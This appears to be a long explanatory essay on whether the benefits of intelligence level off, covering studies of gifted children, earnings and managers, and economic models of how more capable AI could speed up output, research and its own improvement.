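An ordinary school test can't measure these differences because nearly everyone in the group would get full marks, so the researchers gave the children the SAT, a college entrance exam for 17-year-olds. Lubinski and Benbow, who direct the study, divided over 2,300 participants into quarters by score and followed up more than 25 years later (*Intellectual Precocity*, 2021). Those in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the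 top 5%.

Lubinski and Kell (2018) give odds ratios of 2.31 and 4.55 for two of these comparisons. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 5% of the bottom quarter had achieved something, a ratio of 2.31 would mean that about 11% of the top quarter had, and a ratio of 4.55 would mean about 19%.

Better degrees among the highest scorers don't fully explain the gap. Park, Lubinski and Benbow studied 1,586 participants in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008). Among people with the same highest degree, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, those with better maths scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

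The advantage continues within the top 1%. Lubinski and Benbow also describe 320 people who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, most of whom had estimated IQs of at least 160. Of these, 44% earned doctorates, compared with under 2% of the general population, and 15% held patents, compared with about 1%. As a group, they had accomplished more than typical members of the top 1%.

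A reader of Stewart-Williams's post passes on the writer Erik Hoel's objection that the children in the study had extra help as well as talent. In one of the groups, 95% of the participants had skipped grades, taken college courses early or had some other form of accelerated schooling. This is a good reason not to credit all of their lead over the general population to ability. The objection is weaker for comparisons within the group, because nearly everyone in it had such help, but it would still matter if the highest scorers got more or better help than the others.

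These results are hard to reconcile with a plateau at 120. They say much less about diminishing returns, because patents and doctorates are rare. Imagine that ability and achievement both follow the bell-shaped *normal curve*, and that the correlation between them is 0.4. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) Every 15 IQ points then bring the same average gain in achievement, but the chance of reaching the top 1% of achievement grows faster and faster:

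| IQ | Average achievement, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of being in the top 1% of achievement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 115 | 0.4 | 1.8% |
| 130 | 0.8 | 4.8% |
| 145 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 160 | 1.6 | 21% |

The last column would rise by more at each step up to 145 even if the average gains shrank from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.2. So patents can rise steeply even if achievement generally has diminishing returns. Which column matters more depends on what we want from clever people. A hospital that needs a hundred competent nurses should look at the average, while a foundation hoping to fund one great discovery should look at the chance of an extreme result.

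### How able high earners are

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) asked how able high earners are, rather than how much able people earn. They matched the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a test the army had given them at 18 or 19. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2%, according to Linköping University (2023).

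In a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, the economist Marko Terviö (2023) looked for the same plateau in Finnish data and found none. He used army test scores of men born between 1962 and 1974 and their average earnings from age 35 to 45, the same ages as in the Swedish study. He had a test score and all eleven years of earnings for 336,000 of the men. The test had three parts of 40 multiple-choice questions each. Terviö combined the parts with the weights that best predicted earnings, but he also tried the army's own nine-point score, which is close to the one the Swedish study used.

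Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish graphs look almost the same. Within the top tenth, average ability in Finland keeps rising, and by more with each percentile of earnings. Of the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% had the highest score on the nine-point scale. In Sweden, the share of earners with the highest score levelled off above the 90th percentile of earnings and fell steeply above the 97th.

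Neither graph directly answers whether more ability brings more money. To see why, suppose that ability and income follow normal curves with a correlation of 0.4, as in the table above. The top 1% of earners are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in income. Their average ability is only

$$0.4 \times 2.67 = 1.07$$

standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 116. Yet in this imaginary country every extra point of ability brings the same extra income, all the way up. Top earners are only moderately clever because income also depends on other things, such as luck and ambition, and most of the people at the top had plenty of those too. The calculation works equally well in the other direction, so the cleverest 1% have an average income only 1.07 standard deviations above the mean.

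The same assumptions give average ability at other income levels. The next table compares these averages with Terviö's results. It shows ability as a percentile, so 60 means a higher score than 60% of men.

| Position in earnings | Average ability percentile if the relation is a straight line | Average ability percentile of Finnish men |
|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60 | 60 |
| 90th percentile | 65 | 68 |
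| Top 1% | 78 | 80 |

In the Finnish figures, ability rises more from one income percentile to the next at the top than in the middle. Neighbouring percentiles are also much further apart in income at the top, so a straight-line relationship between ability and income would produce almost as much steepening. Terviö's result is therefore good evidence against a plateau in Finland, but not evidence that returns to ability increase.

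If ability and earnings in Sweden were linearly related, we should expect top earners to average only about one standard deviation above the mean in ability, but we should not expect that average to level off among them. With a correlation of 0.4, average ability should have risen from about 0.5 standard deviations at the 90th percentile of earnings to 1.07 in the top 1%.

Even if pay doesn't rise with ability among top earners, that doesn't mean ability has stopped paying. Take a hundred people with an IQ of 100, a hundred with 115 and a hundred with 130. Ten people in the first group get senior jobs, twenty in the second and thirty in the third. An ordinary job pays €40,000. A senior job pays €80,000, except that one senior employee in ten is lucky and gets €160,000.

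Average income in the three ability groups is €44,800, €49,600 and €54,400, a rise of €4,800 with each step up. But people who earn €160,000 have the same average IQ, 120, as people who earn €80,000. A researcher who looked only at high earners would therefore find that ability makes no difference to their pay, even though average income rises steadily with ability when everyone is included.

The economist's approach is the relevant one for choosing a level of intelligence, because the choice depends on what more intelligence will bring. Terviö also analyzed his data this way and found that men's average position in the earnings ranking rose in almost a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability, and slightly faster above that. He also cites research on Finnish inventors by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, which found that about 7% of men with the highest score on the visual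 puzzles had filed patents, compared with less than 1% of men below the median.

### Why the ability of top earners might level off

Keuschnigg and his colleagues think that luck and family background matter more than ability at the top. But if luck follows a normal curve and adds to the effect of ability, average ability still rises in a straight line with income, no matter how important luck is. Luck flattens the line only if a few people get enormous windfalls, because a huge income is then more likely to come from a windfall than from exceptional ability.

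Average ability can dip among the most successful people when each success makes the next one more likely. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model of this by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, in which imaginary workers face a series of trials. The most skilled workers gain little from early success because they were going to succeed anyway. Moderately skilled workers can gain a lot from a lucky start, and there are many more of them, so they fill most of the places at the very top. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, shows a similar result without this feedback. Performance in their model is just skill plus chance, yet as selection gets stricter, the average skill of those selected can rise at first and then fall. That could explain the slight dip in cognitive ability among Sweden's top 1% of earners.

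Risk-taking is another possibility. *A normative theory of luck* describes a model by the organisation theorist James March in which many firms compete to come first. With enough competitors, the winner is likely to be the firm whose results vary most, even if its average is poor. If some people take similar risks with their careers, the highest incomes will go to those whose risks succeed.

None of these explanations easily accounts for the difference between Sweden and Finland, whose labour market is not obviously less subject to luck than Sweden's. Terviö calls the difference a mystery and suggests looking at the data first. Business owners can often take their earnings as capital income, which does not appear in wage records, and the two countries may classify such income differently. Future top earners in Sweden may also have tried less hard on the test, which they took before their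 military service.

In the basic Finnish records, Statistics Finland replaces every wage in the top 1% for a given year with the median wage of that group. Terviö worries that this could hide some of the relation between ability and earnings. But it could also exaggerate the relation, because a man with one year of exceptionally high pay no longer outranks a man who is paid very well every year. The replacement affects few wages below the very top, so it can't account for the whole difference between the countries.

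Keuschnigg and his colleagues acknowledge that their data cover only men in Sweden and only cognitive skill (University of Amsterdam, 2023). Until someone explains why Finland differs, the Swedish plateau is weak evidence for general claims about high incomes and even weaker evidence for claims about the value of intelligence.

### Managers who seem too clever

The best-known evidence for a peak comes from managers. In 1985, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that a leader can be too intelligent for a group. He assumed that people can follow a leader who is up to one standard deviation more intelligent than they are, and that people more intelligent than the leader will find fault. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the group that scores below $z$, where $z$ is the leader's score in standard deviations above the group's mean, the leader's influence is

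$$[\Phi(z) - \Phi(z-1)] - [1 - \Phi(z)]$$

The first bracket is the share of less intelligent people who can still follow the leader, and the second is the share of potential critics. A cleverer leader has fewer critics but also loses more of the audience. The difference between the two shares is greatest at $z = \tfrac{1}{2} + \ln 2$, so the ideal leader is about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, above the group average.

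Antonakis, House and Simonton studied 379 middle managers in Europe, America and elsewhere to test whether leadership ratings peak at a certain IQ. About eight people who knew each manager, mostly subordinates, filled in a questionnaire about how the manager led. The researchers had IQ scores for only 171 of the managers, who averaged about 111. They expected the peak at an IQ of 124 and found it at about 120.

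The bend was fairly large, adding 3.4 percentage points to $R^2$ on average, while a straight line for intelligence had added only half a point. Around an IQ of 106, managers one standard deviation higher in intelligence got ratings 0.55 standard deviations better, but around 128 they got ratings 0.37 standard deviations worse. The bend appeared for eight of the ten styles people associate with good leadership, but not for the styles they associate with bad leadership.

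The downward part of the curve is based on few people. Given the average and spread of the scores, we should expect only about 38 of the 171 managers to have an IQ above 120, and about ten above 130. The sample also includes only people who had already become managers. Someone who became a manager without a high IQ probably had other strengths, such as charm, which can make intelligence look less useful than it is.

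The ratings also measure how good a leader seems, as Antonakis and colleagues stress. They mention that historians' ratings of American presidents correlate at 0.55 with estimates of the presidents' intelligence. Presidents seem to benefit from intelligence, even if voters don't always like it.

If Simonton's theory is right, the best IQ for a leader depends on the average IQ of the group. In a group with an average of 130, the ideal leader would have an IQ of 148. Gladwell's 120 would then be roughly the best level for managing ordinary office staff, but would have no special significance for other kinds of work. The theory also assumes that leaders don't simplify what they say, since that might sound condescending. Anyone who learned to explain difficult ideas simply, without talking down to people, could avoid the penalty for having a higher IQ than the ideal.

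### Intelligence and depression

Clever people seem, on average, to be happier than others, despite their reputation for being unhappy. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review of earlier research, reports that people with high cognitive ability are less likely to develop physical or mental disorders.

Czerwiński and colleagues used two American surveys to look for a change of direction near the top of the intelligence range, which an average can hide. In the older survey, with 8,474 participants, depression fell as intelligence rose, up to an IQ of 132 for men and 126 for women, and then rose slightly, much more gradually than it had fallen. In the newer survey, with 6,472 participants, distress was lowest at an IQ of 115 for men and 123 for women. Above those scores, it rose a little for women and showed no clear change for men.

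Czerwiński and colleagues also found that the questionnaires don't measure the same thing at every level of intelligence, which weakens the mild evidence these curves seem to give that people can be too intelligent for their own happiness. Highly intelligent people's answers were less closely tied to the underlying state the questions are meant to measure. Someone who reports restless sleep may be depressed or may just have a deadline, and the balance between such reasons seems to change with intelligence.

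Scores therefore can't be compared between people at different levels of intelligence. This weakens the evidence for the upturn, and also for the finding that depression falls as intelligence rises at lower levels, at least where that finding comes from questionnaires like these. Medical diagnoses avoid this problem. Czerwiński and colleagues cite a study of over a million Swedish men in which the risk of bipolar disorder also changed direction at high intelligence, so high intelligence may still have some drawback.

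### Ranks, rivals and the limits of human ability

Because IQ scores only rank people, a straight line between IQ and income doesn't show that returns to intelligence are constant. But a plateau in income would appear however the scores were spaced. These studies are therefore much better evidence against a threshold at an IQ of 120 than about whether returns diminish.

The studies also provide no evidence about minds beyond the human range. Only about one person in 30,000 has an IQ above 160, and a benefit that keeps growing from 100 to 160 could level off at 200.

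The researchers also did not make anyone more intelligent. Able children tend to have other advantages, and in Gladstone and Barrett's British sample, ability at age ten correlated with family income at 0.26. Researchers can adjust for the advantages they have measured, but part of the apparent return to intelligence may still come from having well-off parents.

The greatest difficulty is that nearly all the outcomes benefit the person who achieves them and may not benefit anyone else. In the example of the three hundred employees, an extra 15 IQ points raised a person's chance of a senior job by ten percentage points. But if the company has only sixty senior jobs, making everyone 15 points cleverer improves nobody's chance of promotion, although the employees may still do their jobs better.

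Pay can also be much lower than a person's value to others. A scientist who cures a common disease may get a salary and a prize, while millions of patients get their health back. Patents and publications are closer to what society gains from clever people, but they too partly reward finishing first. When two laboratories are a month apart on the same discovery, the cleverer team gets all the credit, even though the world gets the result only a month sooner because of it.

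## Economic models of what limits output when intelligence is plentiful

In 2024, Amodei proposed asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon, as an economist asks about the marginal return to labour or land. He rejects two extreme views, that a superintelligent system would solve every scientific and practical problem within days, and that progress depends so heavily on data and institutions that better thinking would add almost nothing.

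Amodei lists several things that can hold back even a very intelligent system. Events in the outside world take time, since cells divide at a fixed pace and many experiments have to wait for earlier results. Data may be missing, as in particle physics. People set limits through laws, habits and rules for clinical trials. The laws of physics set others, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

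The remaining factor is unpredictability. In a chaotic system where the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand.

Some of these limits weaken with time. Cleverer doctors can't speed up a trial that follows patients for five years, but a cleverer biologist might find a substance in the blood that predicts the outcome after six months, so the next trial could be much shorter. Amodei expects the other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, and intelligence to gradually overcome many of them, though never physical laws.

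He is especially hopeful about biology, where he thinks more talented researchers could make major discoveries at least ten times as often. He points out that a few people make many of these discoveries, and that some came long after they were possible. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. This is some evidence for his view, but hindsight makes a missed idea look easier than it was. Scientists who have made one discovery also tend to get better laboratories and more money, which help them make another.

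### A physical sector and an intelligence sector

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording argues in *Intelligence saturation* that a baseball player with an infinitely intelligent brain would still miss some balls, because arms can move only so fast. He and the economist Ioana Marinescu turned this idea into a model of the whole economy.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. The intelligence sector contains everything people can do remotely, such as writing software. The physical sector contains work that needs a body in a particular place, including work that takes a lot of thought, such as surgery, classroom teaching and arguing in court.

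People and ordinary machines together produce a physical output, $P$. People and AI systems produce an intelligence output, $I$. The economy then combines the two into its final output, $Y$:

$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The weight $\tau$ measures the importance of the physical sector. The exponent $\rho$ determines the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If intelligence becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical output, producers will raise the ratio of intelligence to physical output by about $\sigma$ percent. Economists call this a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, because $\sigma$ does not depend on how much of each input is used.

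Kording and Marinescu focus on the case where $I$ grows and $P$ stays fixed, because $I$ grows much faster. The price of having AI do a given task has been halving about every six months, while the capital used in American production grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. If both rates continued for ten years, AI would become about a million times cheaper and capital would grow by about 40%.

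For example, if the two sectors have equal weight and physical output is fixed at 1, the formula becomes $Y = 2I/(1+I)$ with an elasticity of 0.5 and $Y = (1+\sqrt{I})^2/4$ with an elasticity of 2.

| Intelligence | Output at an elasticity of 0.5 | Output at an elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| No limit | 2 | No limit |

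Both columns show diminishing returns, starting from a point where a small increase in intelligence raises output by half as much. At an elasticity of 0.5, that marginal return falls towards zero and output levels off. At an elasticity of 2, it never falls below a quarter, so output can grow without limit. An elasticity of 1 separates the two cases.

This lets Kording and Marinescu restate a long quarrel between economists and AI researchers as a disagreement about the value of a measurable elasticity. Someone who expects AI to change the economy moderately can assume a value below 1, and someone who expects explosive growth can assume a value above 1.

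### How high the ceiling is

So far nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical inputs. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, which other economists estimated for capital and labour in American manufacturing. They reason that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like an intelligence input. The analogy is loose, because factory workers supply physical effort as well as thought, and a computer is capital although it supplies intelligence. There is even less evidence for the weight of 0.20 on the physical sector, which they chose as an illustration, partly because it makes wages first rise and then fall as automation spreads.

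Even if we knew that the elasticity was below 1, we wouldn't know whether the plateau was low enough to matter. If both sectors start at 1, output can never exceed $\tau^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$ times its starting level. Kording and Marinescu try elasticities from 0.5 to about 0.9 and weights from 0.10 to 0.35, which give these ceilings:

| Elasticity | Physical weight 0.35 | Physical weight 0.20 | Physical weight 0.10 |
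|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 11 | 32 |
| 0.9 | about 13,000 | about 2 million | 1 billion |

The model's main values allow output to grow at most about elevenfold. With these values, a thousand times as much intelligence already raises output to 10.5 times its starting level, so the plateau arrives early. If the elasticity is 0.9 and the weight is unchanged, the same increase in intelligence raises output to 154 times its starting level, and nearly all of the possible growth is still to come. Output would still have a limit, but it would be too far off for anyone living in that economy to notice.

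Kording and Marinescu's other evidence is too general to settle the matter. They cite the Swedish plateau in ability among top earners, which did not appear in Finland. They also cite estimates that research productivity falls by 8% to 10% a year, that computers and communications technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth, and that American workers who used generative AI in 2024 reported saving 5.4% of their working time. An elasticity below 1 would fit all of this, but research could also become less productive because the easiest discoveries come first, and a new technology can add little to growth because firms are slow to reorganise around it. The 2024 figure also concerns AI systems far weaker than today's.

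The division of income would be a better guide. In the worked example, half of all income goes to the intelligence sector at the start, if each input earns its marginal return. After intelligence has grown tenfold, the sector's share is 9% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 76% at an elasticity of 2. So economists could track whether the combined share of income spent on remote work and AI shrinks or grows as AI becomes cheaper. They would have to allow for other changes, such as jobs moving between sectors.

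In the model, AI pushes people out of intelligence work and into physical jobs. A low elasticity of substitution, meaning that virtual services can't easily replace physical ones, protects wages in those jobs but also keeps total output down. Workers and consumers may therefore prefer different elasticities.

A reader of Kording's post raised the strongest objection to holding physical output fixed. Robots may be limited mainly by how well they can think, so better AI would expand the physical sector too. In the example, if physical output rises from 1 to 10, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 rises from 2 to 20. Kording and Marinescu answer that we could instead separate work that only people can do from work that any machine can do. The formula would still apply, but the fixed part of the economy might be much smaller and the ceiling correspondingly higher.

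### When research has to wait for its slowest tasks

The two-sector formula leaves out that a cleverer scientist might also discover better ways of using the same factories and hospitals. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks Amodei's question about research itself. He models a research project as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In his model, how much AI speeds up the project depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how well it does them and how much a slow task delays the others.

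Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated the strength of these delays in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Their result for the typical field corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. However, they compared combinations of people, and machines may behave differently.

At this elasticity, research works like a series of stages whose times add up. If a laboratory divides its budget optimally, each stage's share of the time equals its share of the budget. Laboratories spend about a third of their budgets on inputs other than labour. Jones considers what would happen if these inputs became infinitely productive. Their third of the time would disappear, making research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could also spend the money it had spent on them on people, who would then finish their stages 1.5 times as fast. Together, the two gains would make research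 $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$ times as fast. Any further gain would require machines to take over some of the people's work.

In general, if infinitely capable AI takes over tasks that account for a share $s$ of the budget, research becomes $1/(1-s)^2$ times as fast.

| Tasks that infinitely capable AI performs | Share of the original budget that went to all other tasks | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
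| Half of what machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| Everything machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| Everything machines do now and a quarter of people's tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| Everything machines do now and nine-tenths of people's tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

Jones's main result is that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. To make research ten times as fast, AI must take over at least about half of people's tasks, however good it is at each one. If it takes over 60%, machines must also become about a hundred times as productive on average, while at 80% a tenfold improvement is enough.

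This bears on both where to use AI and how intelligent to make it. A laboratory manager who already has excellent AI for analysing data would gain more from adequate AI for the tasks that still delay the lab's work than from even better analysis. But the two questions are linked, because AI may have to become more intelligent before it can do those tasks at all.

Experience with older machines supports Jones. A computer does in a minute a matrix inversion that could take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. His figures, however, assume that laboratories can hire any number of researchers at the same wage. If there are no more researchers to hire, the money saved on machines is useless and the gain in the second row falls from 2.25 to 1.5.

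A second delay can arise when several fields contribute to one goal. For example, a cure for heart disease lengthens lives by less if the same patients then die of cancer. Jones therefore expects a whole economy's progress to depend heavily on its slowest fields.

A limit on the speed of progress is still much less restrictive than a limit on output. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year, as in the United States, becomes 2.6% when multiplied by the 1.44 in the first row. Over 150 years, people would become about 15 times as productive at 1.8% and about 47 times as productive at 2.6%. The gain might not last, because discoveries may get harder to make as knowledge advances. Jones cites evidence that they do, in the wider economy and in computer chip design, so the first effects of better AI should be larger than the later ones.

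The limits also differ between fields. Experiments are much of the work in drug development and particle physics, while nearly all of the work in pure mathematics and software design is thinking. AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026.

### Intelligence that makes more intelligence

AI research is partly software design, so AI may be able to speed up its own improvement. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Amodei expects AI to help build more powerful AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will still limit what the improved systems can do in the world.

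Yudkowsky's 2013 paper is mainly about whether an intelligence explosion is possible. He argues that it depends on the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*. A system uses its intelligence to develop faster hardware or better algorithms, which increase its ability to think, and it can then use that greater ability to make further improvements. Selection among our ancestors worked differently, because a cleverer hominid could not use its extra intelligence to redesign its own brain.

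The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that reinvestment can go on for ever and still achieve little. Give the first system an intelligence of 1, and let each generation gain half as much as the one before:

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \dots = 2$$

No generation ever reaches twice the intelligence of the first. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that shrinking gains can also add up to infinity. The standard example is

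$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots$$

This sum passes 2 after three generations and eventually passes any number, but it grows very slowly. After a thousand generations it is still below 7.5, and it takes more than 12,000 to pass 10.

Walsh has shown mathematically that endless self-improvement need not lead to unlimited intelligence, and Yampolskiy that diminishing returns alone don't prevent it. To know which series is closer to the truth, we would have to measure the gains. We would also have to know how long each generation takes. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations will fit into two years. Intelligence would still end up at less than double its starting level with Walsh's gains, but with Yampolskiy's it would grow without limit, at least until it reached the limits of the hardware.

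Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say what doubling it would mean. A system with twice the intelligence on some scale might be slightly better at chess, or it might be able to do things no person has thought of. It is safer to ask about something researchers can count, such as the computing power a system needs to do a given job.

### Efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks when AI progress could keep accelerating without additional computing power or human researchers. Standard models of research add up all the labour, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the best researcher in the field. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible and distinguishes two kinds of progress.

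In Tadepalli's model, *capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. Doing a task better counts as efficiency because he treats one excellent piece of work as equivalent to several adequate ones on the same task.

An example shows why progress needs both. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough computing power to run AI systems that do the work of 900 more. The AI can do half of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Tadepalli's formula gives the laboratory's research output, measured as the equivalent number of researchers who could do any task.

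| Change | Research output |
|---|---|
| None | 360 |
| AI becomes 100 times as efficient | 400 |
| AI becomes able to do every task | 1,000 |
| Both | 90,100 |

Greater efficiency alone hardly raises output, because the laboratory still has to wait for people to do their half of the tasks. Greater capability alone helps more at first, but the same computing power now has to cover twice as many tasks, and output can't exceed the combined work of all the people and AI systems. With both improvements, output rises 250-fold.

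Each improvement in AI also makes the next one harder to find, so progress can accelerate for long only if two returns are both greater than 1. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. The capability return is the number of times the same doubling of research doubles the ceiling set by the tasks people still do.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency and capability returns from recent history. The efficiency of AI grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07, barely enough. For capability, he uses the length of the tasks AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He also estimates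 that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that was still beyond it. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

The estimates are very uncertain. One study that Tadepalli uses found that efficiency improved more than threefold a year, while another found only about 9% a year after excluding gains that depend on the size of the system. When he drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect scattered published estimates. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. The rate of efficiency progress is also the most useful input to learn, because knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold.

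Tadepalli's model counts the computing power that runs the AI systems doing research, but leaves out the computing power AI researchers need to test their ideas. If experiments are the slowest task, progress could stall even with both returns above 1. On the other hand, the model assumes that some tasks will always need humans. If AI took over all of them, people would no longer slow progress, and we would need a different model to predict what happened next.

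### The sudden fall in OpenAI's losses

In November 2026, OpenAI published unusually direct evidence about its progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies to use the same measure when they agree on safety standards, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The measure comes from *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. For each prediction, it gives a probability to every possible next piece. The *loss* is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. *Perplexity* is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces.

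Perplexity can't fall to 1, because nobody can predict every word a person will write. The loss that no model can remove is called irreducible error, and loss usually approaches this limit with diminishing returns. For example, if every tenfold increase in computing power removes a tenth of the avoidable loss, an avoidable loss of 1 falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729.

OpenAI's figures depart from this pattern. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures give the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year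 in the second.

This could be an early sign that AI is speeding up AI research, but the marginal return to research may have fallen at the same time. If OpenAI also increased its computing power and research effort sharply in 2026, it may have got less from each unit than before. Tadepalli's efficiency return depends on progress per unit of research, but the chart's horizontal axis shows only when OpenAI released each model.

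A LessWrong user offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to make pretraining work on a larger scale. Around March 2026, it completed a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. On this account, human researchers had been making steady progress, and the loss fell quickly once OpenAI could finally use all of that progress. The writer doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless another is shown to be better.

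Loss also doesn't measure a large part of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, companies train their models with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful answers and actions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A company can therefore make its models much more capable without lowering their pretraining loss.

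The reverse may have happened in 2026. Two broad indexes of capability did not change pace when the losses of OpenAI's models did, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a change in one measure might not show up in the other.

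The next few models should help to distinguish the explanations. If OpenAI was catching up, its models' loss should fall more slowly once it has used the research it had saved up. If AI has begun to drive its own improvement, the loss should keep falling quickly even when OpenAI's computing power and staff grow no faster. Outsiders would need to know how much computing power and how many staff went into each model to tell which is happening.

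## How much capability tasks can use, measured on AI systems

In March 2026, François Chollet described intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder, which makes hardly any difference once the ball is nearly spherical. He thinks clever people are near the bound but not at it. He says machines will also have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he expects people to get most of those benefits from tools. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes the passage and calls it mostly wrong, but agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height.

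In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill at new tasks. A guessing game shows why this efficiency can have a limit. One player thinks of a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the other asks yes-or-no questions to find it. Trying the numbers in order takes about 500 questions on average, while halving the range each time takes at most ten. No question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining numbers, so no player, however intelligent, can be sure of finishing in nine.

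By this definition, AI models may not be very intelligent. Meta trained its Llama 3 models (2024) on more than 15 trillion *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A 13-year-old has heard or read perhaps 100 million words. A model that can do more than the child has also had over a hundred thousand times as much experience. So even if Chollet's ratio has a ceiling, AI systems could keep improving, because their makers can also give them more experience. For someone deciding how much capability to build, it is more useful to know whether success at tasks levels off as capability grows.

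### The part of a forecast nobody can improve

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect success at many tasks to level off as AI becomes more capable. They think few real tasks resemble chess, where human limitations matter so much that machines can far outperform people. At other tasks, they think much of the remaining error is irreducible and people are already close to the lowest error possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events such as elections.

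Forecasters often measure their errors with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability $p$ and the forecaster says $f$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

No forecaster can reduce the first term, and the second comes from the forecaster's own error. For an event with an 80% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster scores 0.16 on average. Someone who says 60% averages 0.20, and four-fifths of that score would remain however much they improved.

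The true probability here means the best one the available evidence allows. A new opinion poll can therefore lower the irreducible part, and a cleverer forecaster might think to commission one.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI models with people on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of predictions about future events. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 after an adjustment for difficulty, where lower is better. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, which was better than the general public. Based on the models' rate of progress, the institute expected them to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

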